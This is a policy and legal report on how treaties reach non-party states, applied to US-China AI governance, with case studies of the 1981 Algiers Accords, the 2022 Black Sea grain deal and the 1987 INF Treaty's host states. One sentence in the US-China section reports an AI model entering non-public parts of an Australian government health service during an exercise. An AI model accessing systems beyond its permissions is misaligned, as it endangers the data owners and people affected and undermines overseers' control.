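# Third-party and intermediary commitments in the multilateral governance of advanced AI

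## Why a treaty does not bind states that stay out, and the ways around that

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that have consented to it, called its parties, and generally no one else. A state outside the treaty is called a third state, or non-party. Many agreements have nonetheless depended on third states, or on territories, companies and banks that cannot sign treaties, and governments have developed several legal devices for reaching them.

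Advanced AI raises the same difficulty. The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, so an agreement to limit or inspect those systems would probably start with those two countries. But the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, data centres in other countries rent out computing power across borders, and private companies train the models. The Netherlands, Taiwan, the countries with the data centres and the companies would all be absent parties, because the agreement would depend on what they do even if they had no part in negotiating it.

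### The rule on third states

Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. What counts as consent depends on whether the treaty would impose an obligation or grant a right.

Article 35 sets two conditions for a treaty to impose a duty on an outsider. The parties must intend the provision to create that duty, and the outsider must accept it expressly and in writing. Neither silence nor following the provision in practice is enough. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the convention, reasoned that the written acceptance amounts to a second agreement between the outsider and the parties, and that this agreement, rather than the treaty itself, binds the outsider.

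Article 36 still requires that the parties intend to give the outside state a right, but it presumes that state's assent until there is some sign to the contrary. Lawyers want proof that a state agreed to a duty because a duty limits its freedom, whereas a state can leave an unwanted right unused. A state that exercises a right must also meet any conditions attached to it. An AI agreement could use this rule by offering any state access to advanced chips on condition that the chips stay open to inspection.

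Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted a duty, revoking or changing it takes the consent of both the parties and that state, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties can revoke a right without the third state's consent, unless they intended that consent to be required. A third state that wants to rely on a right should therefore get that requirement in writing.

The standard example is the Free Zones case, decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1932. After Napoleon's defeat, the European powers set up customs-free zones around Geneva, on what is now French soil, so that the city could trade with its surroundings. Article 435 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles described the zones as out of date and left France and Switzerland to settle their future. France argued that the article had abolished the zones, and in 1923 it moved its customs posts up to the border.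 But Switzerland was not a party to the treaty. The court held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and the Swiss government had expressly reserved its position on the zones in a note of May 1919. France had to pull its customs line back. The court also said that states can give an outsider an enforceable right if they wish, but that this intention should not be lightly presumed.

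A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open. Custom is law that grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, and American officials still treat much of it as binding custom. Custom is hard to prove. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to follow a method for dividing the seabed from a 1958 convention that it had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice looked for extensive and nearly uniform practice, including by the states most affected, and for evidence that those states thought the law required it, but did not find enough of either.

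Customary law looks like a slow way, at best, to bind states that stay out of an AI treaty. Custom develops from state practice, and states have almost no practice of limiting AI training. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it. The United States is already objecting. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

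### Devices for reaching outsiders

Negotiators have five main ways of working within or around the rule:

- An intermediary is a state or organisation that receives, records or carries out the promises of two sides that will not contract directly, as Algeria did for the United States and Iran in 1981. A neutral custodian can also hold assets in escrow and release them when someone certifies that a stated condition has come true.
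- A side agreement is a separate agreement that brings an outsider's territory, assets or conduct under the main treaty. The European countries that housed American missiles signed one in 1987.
- A clause keyed to outsiders' conduct changes what the parties owe each other when an outsider acts. An escalator clause, for instance, lets parties exceed a limit if an outsider exceeds it, and an entry-into-force condition keeps a treaty from binding anyone until, say, a listed group of states has ratified.
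- Penalties on non-parties make staying out expensive. They include bans on trade with non-parties and secondary sanctions, which one state imposes on foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country.
- A decision of the UN Security Council can bind every UN member, including states that never joined the treaty in question.

Only some of these devices create duties for the outsider. A side agreement does, because the outsider signs it, which satisfies Article 35. A Security Council decision does too, based on the consent states gave when they joined the UN. An escalator clause puts no duty on the outsider and so needs no consent from it. Penalties leave the outsider legally free to refuse, but are meant to make refusing worse for it than accepting. They also affect companies more directly than the other devices do, because a firm can lose a market or a supplier whatever its government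 has signed.

### Off-ramps and the default rules on exit

An off-ramp is any clause that lets a party lawfully leave, suspend, loosen or reverse a commitment. The simplest is a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice. Arms control treaties typically require three months to a year of notice, and often require the departing state to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An expiry date ends a commitment unless the parties renew it. A suspension clause pauses performance but leaves the treaty in force. An escalator clause is also an off-ramp, because it loosens a limit without anyone having to leave. A snapback restores lifted sanctions unless a vote stops it, which protects the side that lifted them.

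If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention's strict defaults apply. Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 rules out unilateral withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the departing state must give twelve months' notice, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

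Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, such a breach entitles the other party to terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties must agree unanimously to end it or to shut out the violator. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The drafters had disarmament in mind, and a cap on AI training would probably qualify too, because one party's cheating could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

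Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they have yet to perform. Courts have been very reluctant to accept this plea. Hungary used it in the 1990s to try to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube, but the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

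None of these defaults helps much when a state outside the treaty causes the problem. A third state that builds an enormous training cluster has not breached the treaty, because it had no obligations under it, so Article 60 does not apply. Invoking Article 62 would be unlikely to succeed, since anyone negotiating an AI treaty now can foresee that outsiders might catch up. Parties that want a lawful way to respond need to write one into the treaty.

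### The absent parties in AI

The home states of the chip and equipment makers matter because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and chemicals, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the United States and China agreed to cap or count AI chips, any of these states could weaken the count by letting its firms sell to someone else. If they consent to take part, they can easily express that in law, because as recognised states they can sign side agreements.

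Taiwan cannot take on treaty obligations in the ordinary way, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Yet Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, mentions Taiwan only as a sovereignty dispute. President Xi Jinping urged the American side to "do the right thing", and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence.

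Host states, which have another state's or company's chips and data centres on their territory, matter because computing power is easy to use remotely. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, including access through overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Washington can attach conditions to the chips it allows to be exported, but it cannot send inspectors into a building in another country without that country's consent.

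Private laboratories train the models, and their decisions can affect relations between states. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander describe how the American company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release in April 2026 because the model had found unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic shared it with a defensive group that has since grown to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Governments can still constrain such companies through domestic law, sometimes very quickly. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released a version with added safeguards, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both that version and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew the safeguarded version from the public.

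A treaty binds a laboratory only if its home state has the domestic powers to carry out the treaty and is willing to use them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, shows how this can fail. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the US, which had no comprehensive AI law, pushed in negotiations for a treaty that covered only public uses of AI. The text that opened for signature in September 2024 exempts national security uses and most private-sector activity.

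Commitments from developers are less effective for downloadable models, because developers have little control over a model once they release it. Users can download, modify and run the model without the developer's knowledge, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. Securing these models remains an unsolved technical problem. Almost all Chinese models are downloadable, and American policy also encourages downloadable models. Most treaty commitments can resume after a lapse, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so an agreement would have to apply before release.

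A country with no frontier laboratory has little reason to accept limits now and may want concessions for joining later, when it has something to limit. Opening a treaty to such states weakens its terms somewhat. Hoxtell found that in the Council of Europe talks, many European governments preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would adopt, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility. The convention is open to states outside Europe, but China took no part in the talks.

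### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. The current round of talks began with the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, after which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". That is about the closest either government has come to putting parties outside the talks on the agenda.

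Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented the alert proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that they did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue within the same round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). As Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both, with the next round due in November.

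In public, the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while China's foreign ministry calls it an AI dialogue. More seriously, the fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. By mid-November, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

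The channel is also strictly bilateral, though incidents can affect other countries. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If something similar happened again, nothing announced so far would require Washington or Beijing to warn Australia.

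Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the pledge is unclear because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The Chinese account doesn't mention a military pledge. It says that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

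Neither government appears to have published any results from the November dialogue round by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was meant to count as that round. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

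Neither the September arrangement nor the Shenzhen pledge, as the governments have described them, includes a limit on training or chips, a way of checking compliance, or a role for any third state. They also have no withdrawal terms, which are hardly necessary because either side could stop attending. A state can sometimes bind itself by public statement alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A Treasury secretary's television summary of what two presidents said in private falls far short of that kind of statement.

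Some specialists support this modest approach. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms", and that export controls should be handled elsewhere. They want experts from both governments to exchange testing methods and safeguards, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks strong binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. MacCarthy and Schonander also cite a more ambitious view from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

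The parallel approach needs nobody's consent, so no outsider can block it. But it covers only the precautions that each government would take anyway. It does not help a government that would accept a burdensome limit, such as a pause in training, only if its rival and the other capable states accepted it too. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

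## Promises made through a go-between: Algiers in 1981 and the Black Sea in 2022

Two governments that refuse to sign an agreement with each other can still exchange promises if each makes its promise to a third party. Algeria filled that role for the United States and Iran in January 1981, and Türkiye and the United Nations filled it for Russia and Ukraine in July 2022. The Algiers deal freed 52 American hostages, and the tribunal it set up still has cases to decide. The Black Sea deal allowed almost 33 million tonnes of food to leave Ukrainian ports but lasted less than a year.

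Russia and Ukraine were at war throughout, which probably explains most of the difference. But the deals also treated absent parties differently. In 1981 nearly every bank and company whose cooperation mattered either signed something or was under orders from its own government, while the Black Sea deal relied on banks and insurers that had promised nothing.

### Algeria's declarations

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took hostages. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze billions of dollars of Iranian government property under American control. The United States wanted the hostages released and Iran wanted its money back, but Iran's leaders would not deal with the United States directly, so both governments asked Algeria to act as intermediary.

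On 19 January 1981 Algeria issued two declarations in its own name. The main one, *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), opens with an account of how Algeria asked Iran and the United States what each was willing to promise. Algeria then declares, on the basis of "formal adherences" from both governments, that they have made "interdependent commitments". The second declaration, on legal claims, takes the same form. Each government thus accepted Algeria's statement of what it had promised, without having to accept a document from the other.

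The unusual form did not make the promises less binding. American courts have treated the declarations as an executive agreement, an international agreement that a president makes without a Senate vote. The tribunal interprets them under the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties. Algeria itself promised very little. It would certify one fact, and its central bank would pass on instructions about the money. Algeria had no duty to cover the loss if Iran or the United States broke its word.

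The drafting left room to argue about which sentences were promises. The main declaration begins with a general principle that the United States "will restore" Iran's financial position as far as possible. The United States later argued that this was only a preamble. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal disagreed in *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986), because the principle comes straight after the words announcing the commitments and uses the same verb as the paragraphs that everyone agreed were binding.

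### The escrow

Neither side wanted to go first. If the United States paid, Iran could keep the hostages, and if Iran let the hostages go, the United States could keep the money. The declarations solved this by moving the money to a neutral place, where neither side could touch it until the hostages had left:

1. The United States moved Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and from the overseas branches of American banks to the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. The total was $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold.
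2. The Bank of England confirmed that the assets had arrived, and Algeria's central bank told all three governments. Iran then had to bring about the hostages' safe departure immediately.
3. The hostages left Iran on 20 January, and Algeria certified to its central bank that they had gone.
4. On the central bank's instructions, the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to New York to pay off loans that groups of banks with American members had made to Iran. It kept another $1.418 billion in escrow for Iran's other debts to American banks and for disputed sums.
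5. The remainder, about $2.87 billion, went to Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi.

Iran therefore received only a little over a third of the deposit at once. Most of the rest was for its creditors.

Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either side could end its commitments on 72 hours' notice. What happened to the money depended on which side gave notice and whether the hostages got out in time.

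| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives notice, and Algeria certifies the departure | The Bank of England releases the money |
| The United States gives notice, and Algeria certifies the departure within 72 hours | The Bank of England still releases the money |
| The United States gives notice, and 72 hours pass without a certificate | All the money returns to the United States, and the commitments lapse |
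| Iran gives notice | All the money returns to the United States, and the commitments lapse |

The rule in the second row protected Iran. Without it, Washington could have cancelled the deal while the hostages' plane was on the runway and kept both the people and the money. Iran could not abuse the clause, since its own notice only sent the money back. The right to withdraw ended once Algeria had issued its certificate, and the main declaration contains no other withdrawal clause. This seems like the right design for a trade in which one side's performance can't be undone, because it allows withdrawal until that step but not after it.

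The $3.667 billion was more than the loans required, partly because Iran had already paid some of the non-American lenders. By March 1986 the surplus had grown with interest to $485 million and was still in New York. The drafters of the declarations had covered money left over in the other accounts but overlooked this one. American officials had drafted a clarification that would have dealt with the surplus, but Iran had rejected the document containing it. The United States now argued that only fresh negotiations could settle the matter. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that keeping the money indefinitely would be absurd and that the duty to restore Iran's finances included returning it.

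A technical arrangement among the banks had put the $3.667 billion under the Federal Reserve's "sole direction". Iran also argued in that case that these words could not bind it because it had not signed the arrangement. That argument follows from the consent rule.

### Binding the claimants

At the time of the deal, many American companies were suing Iran in American courts. Some had obtained attachments, which are court orders that hold a defendant's property to pay a later judgment. Iran would not get its assets back while these orders stood. The United States therefore promised to cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits and send the claims to arbitration.

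One of the companies, Dames & Moore, had studied sites for a planned Iranian nuclear power plant and said Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it about $3.4 million. According to the judgment as published by FindLaw, a court attached the property of several Iranian banks for the company's benefit. Carter cancelled such attachments on 19 January 1981, and on 24 February President Ronald Reagan suspended every claim that could go to the new tribunal. Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case against Iran and arranged a sheriff's sale of Iranian property in Washington State to collect the money. It sued the US government to stop the orders.

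The Supreme Court took up *Dames & Moore v. Regan* unusually fast because lower courts had disagreed and the government warned that Iran could consider the United States in breach if it did not act by 19 July. The justices found that a 1977 law on economic emergencies let the president cancel the attachments and move the assets. The companies held those attachments under licences that the government could revoke at any time.

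Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. The justices found that neither the 1977 law nor an 1868 law on hostages specifically authorised the president to do so, but they upheld the suspension. According to the Judicial Yuan's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a summary from Taiwan's judicial authorities, they relied on the general character of the laws Congress had passed on international crises and on Congress's long history of accepting presidents' settlements of citizens' claims.

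So a deal that the companies had not negotiated ended their court cases and gave them access to an untried tribunal instead. A lawyer arguing before the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that nobody knew whether the tribunal would ever operate, how long it would take or how certain its results would be. The tribunal also could not hear claims under contracts that reserved disputes for Iran's courts. The hostages did worse, because the United States promised to bar their lawsuits over the seizure and detention.

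The security behind the exchange made it tolerable for the companies. In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets, this time from bank branches on American soil. The first $1 billion went into a security account that could be used only for claims against Iran, and the rest went to Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever payments took it below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award. Winners could also enforce their awards in the courts of any country.

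The parties needed another outsider to agree to host the account. In July 1981 the United States and the Netherlands exchanged diplomatic notes, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981). The Dutch government agreed that its central bank would manage the bank holding the money. The notes made the funds immune from attachment and barred the bank from investing them in the United States or Iran. This was a side agreement of the kind section 1 describes, with the outsider's acceptance in writing.

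### The tribunal's record

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members. Iran and the United States each appoint three, and those six choose three more from other countries. By its own count, the tribunal received about 1,000 claims of $250,000 or more and 2,800 smaller ones before the deadline in January 1982. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* gives a higher figure, about 4,700 private American claims, and puts the awards to American companies and citizens at more than $2.5 billion.

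Much of this money came from settlements. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Data Investigation of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* (2019) attributes $1.5 billion of Iran's estimated $2 billion in liabilities to settlements that Iran endorsed. In 1990 the two governments settled the small claims as a group for a lump sum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* records 1,066 awards on 3,066 of these claims. The successful claimants received all of their principal and about 35% of their interest.

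Iran refilled the security account for many years and then stopped. In November 1992 the balance fell to about $254 million, and it stayed below the $500 million minimum. Iran argued that the remaining money was enough because, by its estimate, the two private claims still pending came to no more than $62 million before interest. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found Iran in breach in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). The judges reasoned that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as claims were paid but had chosen a fixed minimum, and that no one could verify that the remaining money was enough without first deciding every remaining claim. They also rejected Iran's plea of changed circumstances, because lower oil prices and a dwindling number of claims had been foreseeable in 1981. They did not order Iran to pay, but said they expected it to comply.

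The United States also broke its promise to terminate the lawsuits. Iran complained that Reagan's order only suspended them, according to Quimbee's *Iran v. United States*. In 2014 the judges held that the United States had not met its duty to end the litigation and awarded Iran $842,468 for the legal costs of defending itself in American courts, the American Society of International Law reported.

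Both governments kept using the tribunal despite these breaches. Iran had billions of dollars in claims, mostly for military equipment that the Shah had bought before the revolution and never received. *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (McAsey, 2016) describes a January 2016 deal in which the United States agreed to return $400 million from an arms-purchase account and pay $1.3 billion in interest. Iran released American prisoners at almost the same time, and Republicans called the payment a ransom. The settlement shows that pending claims can be useful to diplomats long after the original crisis.

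The tribunal has since finished with private claims, and only disputes between the two states remain. It heard the largest of these in 2019 and had still not ruled on it by February 2026, according to Mondaq.

The promise now under most strain is the United States' pledge, in the first numbered paragraph of the main declaration, not to intervene "politically or militarily" in Iran's internal affairs. No money backed that pledge. In February 2026 Iran registered a new case, A-34, over the American strikes of June 2025. It asked for an order to stop all interference and for guarantees that the violations would not recur, The New Region reported. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign. Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026) cites reports of more than 13,000 targets struck in 39 days. Pakistan, another go-between,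 announced a peace agreement in June, but the ceasefire broke down within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

Iran can still get a hearing, because the 1982 deadline does not apply to disputes about the declarations themselves. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* predicts that the United States will reuse its defence from an older case about sanctions and alleged covert operations. In that case it argued that its pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs was a general political commitment that created no legal obligation, and that its conduct concerned international security rather than Iran's internal affairs. Aceris Law answers the first argument by noting that the declaration allows arbitration over any of its provisions. The 1986 award on the opening principle also helps Iran, though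 a pledge about what American "policy" will be is weaker than a promise to return assets.

The security argument looks harder to sustain for 2026 than for 2025, because American leaders publicly urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran will probably wait a long time for a decision either way, since the tribunal takes these cases roughly in order and the older one has been pending since 1996. Even if Iran won, it would have to find a country whose courts would enforce an award against the United States.

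Over four decades, the promises backed by a deposit mostly led to payment, even when a party was in breach. The non-intervention pledge depended on American restraint alone.

### The Black Sea grain deal

Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports and trapped more than 20 million tonnes of grain. Ukraine would not sign anything with Russia, so on 22 July 2022, in Istanbul, the two countries' ministers signed separate copies of the same text with Türkiye and the UN. An adviser to Ukraine's president had said beforehand that Ukraine's obligations would be to Türkiye and the UN, and that Russia would sign a mirror agreement.

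The text opened three ports, Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi. Ukraine guided merchant ships past the mines, and they then followed an agreed corridor to Istanbul. Officials from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN worked there in a joint coordination centre, and their inspectors boarded ships travelling in both directions, mainly to check that none carried weapons to Ukraine. All sides promised not to attack the ships or the port facilities involved. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing, but the first grain ship sailed on 1 August.

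Each side's leverage over the other was its power to stop taking part, since there was no escrow and neither side had anything to forfeit. The deal ran for 120 days and renewed automatically for the same period unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change it. After drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, Russia suspended its participation, but Türkiye, the UN and Ukraine kept the ships moving without it. Russia returned four days later, citing written Ukrainian assurances that the corridor would have no military use. The deal renewed for 120 days in November, but Russia agreed to only 60 more days in March 2023 and another 60 in May, so each renewal became a new negotiation.

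In about a year the corridor carried 32.9 million tonnes on more than 1,000 voyages to 45 countries. Russia complained that little of this reached the poor, and only about 3% went to low-income countries. The UN replied that more than half went to developing countries and that the extra supply lowered prices for everyone. Both figures can be right, because China, the largest buyer, counts as a developing country but not a low-income one.

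In return for agreeing to the corridor, Russia signed a three-year memorandum on the same day in July 2022 in which the UN promised to keep working for unimpeded exports of Russian food and fertiliser. Western sanctions already exempted most of this trade, but banks, insurers and shipping companies often refused it because they feared breaking the sanctions by accident or thought the business was not worth the risk. Neither these companies nor the governments that had imposed the sanctions had signed the memorandum.

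The hardest dispute was over Rosselkhozbank, the state bank that handles much of Russia's farm trade. The European Union had cut it off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and only the EU could reconnect it. The UN looked for workarounds. The American bank JPMorgan processed some payments with encouragement from Washington, and in July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed connecting a subsidiary of Rosselkhozbank instead. Russia wanted the bank itself reconnected. It also wanted spare parts for farm machinery, normal insurance and port access, the release of fertiliser companies' frozen assets, and the reopening of an ammonia pipeline across Ukraine, which an explosion had damaged in June.

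Russia ended its participation in the Black Sea grain deal on 17 July 2023. It said the other side had never carried out the commitments meant to benefit Russia, and that it would return as soon as those commitments were met. Ukraine, the United States and the EU said Russia was using hunger as leverage. They pointed out that Russian grain exports were at or near record levels, and that Russia had for months slowed ship inspections and kept vessels from the port of Pivdennyi.

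The export figures strongly suggest that payment problems were not crippling Russian trade. Still, Russia had a real complaint about the structure of the deal. The UN had promised only to make an effort, and seems to have done so, but Russia wanted results that only the EU, the US and some private firms could deliver. No signatory could resolve the complaint, so Russia could raise it again at every renewal. That August, Ukraine opened its own corridor close to the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, and relied on its weapons rather than Russia's consent to protect it.

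### What a go-between could hold for an AI agreement

Because the United States and China already negotiate face to face, a go-between would be more useful to them as a custodian and a witness than as a collector of signatures. Much of what follows is inference from the two cases above, since the main published idea concerns jointly held keys.

A financial guarantee would work much as it did in 1981. Each government could deposit a bond, which would pay out if a tribunal found a breach, and top it up after each payment. The difficulty is making the bond large enough. The $500 million security account was large compared with the individual claims against Iran, but that sum might be small compared with what a state or company expects to gain from a forbidden training run.

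A custodian could also hold a shipment of chips in a third country and release it once inspectors had access to the buyer's data centre. Chips are easy to count, but they lose value as newer ones appear, so a long dispute would hurt the buyer even if the buyer won. The custodian's country would have to protect the shipment from seizure, as the Netherlands did for the security account. Washington would have to give up in advance its power to block the release under export controls, or it would still control the chips.

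Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke credits the idea to work by Aarne and Petrie and by Scher and Thiergart. The chips would presumably need a new electronic permit every so often, signed by the key-holders, so a party could stop computing already under way by refusing to sign. Finke hopes that somebody builds such a system, but assumes for the paper's analysis that it does not exist. In that case, states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

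If a permit must be signed with both governments' keys, either government can shut down the other's data centres whenever it likes, including during an unrelated crisis. Few governments would accept that for computers that also run banks and hospitals, so the keys would probably have to cover only large training clusters. If a neutral state held a third key and a permit needed any two of the three, neither rival could stop the other alone. The neutral state would decide any disagreement between them, much as Algeria's certificate determined where the money went. This version extrapolates from Algiers, since Finke describes keys held by the signatories themselves. It would also put the neutral state under heavy pressure and would not cover chips that lack the lock.

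Some commitments are also harder for a go-between to certify than others. Algeria had to confirm that 52 people had left Iran, a single event that anyone could check and nobody could reverse. The removal of 10,000 chips from a building would be a similar kind of fact. Confirming that a state is not secretly training a large model would take continuous inspection, and the finding could stop being true the following week. Confirming that a model is safe would be harder still. Finke notes that the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to be worse measures of actual risk, so a go-between would probably end up certifying things that matter less.

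Copied model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot serve as a deposit, because a laboratory that sends them to a custodian still has them and would lose nothing if the deposit were forfeited. The United States, by contrast, no longer had the gold it sent to London. Weights also can't be usefully returned, since a state that has received a model can hand back one copy and keep another. Nor can a training method be returned once engineers have learned it. A deposited copy of the weights could still serve as evidence, for example to check later which model a laboratory had trained.

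Knowledge could, however, be exchanged as the hostages were in 1981. Disclosure is irreversible, but so was the hostages' departure, and the parties dealt with that by putting the money in neutral hands first. If one side agreed to disclose a safety technique or a dangerous flaw, the other could place chips or money in escrow beforehand, and the custodian would release them after certifying the disclosure. The right to cancel would have to end at that moment, as it did in 1981.

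The Black Sea memorandum shows the risk of promising things that other people control. Suppose China accepted inspections in return for a UN promise to help it buy advanced chips. Delivery would depend on American, Dutch and Taiwanese export licences, and on companies and banks that might refuse a lawful sale out of caution. If the agreement also came up for renewal every 60 days, China could threaten to stop inspections each time a shipment was late. In 1981 the US government ordered the companies under its authority to comply, and got written consent from the outsiders it could not order. Doing the same for an AI agreement would require side agreements with the states that control the supplies and the sites.

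## Missiles on allied soil: the 1987 INF Treaty and its host states

On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They were the only parties, but many of the missiles were in other countries. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* uses data the two sides exchanged to show that all 429 American missiles then deployed were on allied soil. The Soviet Union kept 146 of its 857 deployed missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

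Removing the missiles was fairly simple, since each superpower could ship its own weapons home. Inspections were harder to arrange. Article XI of the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side the right to inspect missile sites in "basing countries" as well as on the other's territory. But a Soviet team landing in Frankfurt would still have needed West Germany's consent to travel to the sites there.

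The hosts also had to agree to repeated inspections. Inspectors would check the declared numbers at the start and later confirm that the bases had closed. For 13 years, each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. No more than half of a year's short-notice inspections could take place in any one host state.

### What the five hosts agreed to

The United States signed an agreement with its five host states in Brussels three days after the treaty. Britain later published it as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). It took effect with the treaty on 1 June 1988 and ran for 13 years, as long as the inspections themselves. All five hosts accepted the same terms, though they had very different numbers of missiles:

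| Host state | Deployed US missiles, November 1987 | US missile bases | Where Soviet inspectors landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 182 | 4 | Frankfurt |
| Britain | 119 | 2 | Greenham Common |
| Italy | 108 | 1 | Rome |
| Belgium | 20 | 1 | Brussels |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1 | Schiphol |

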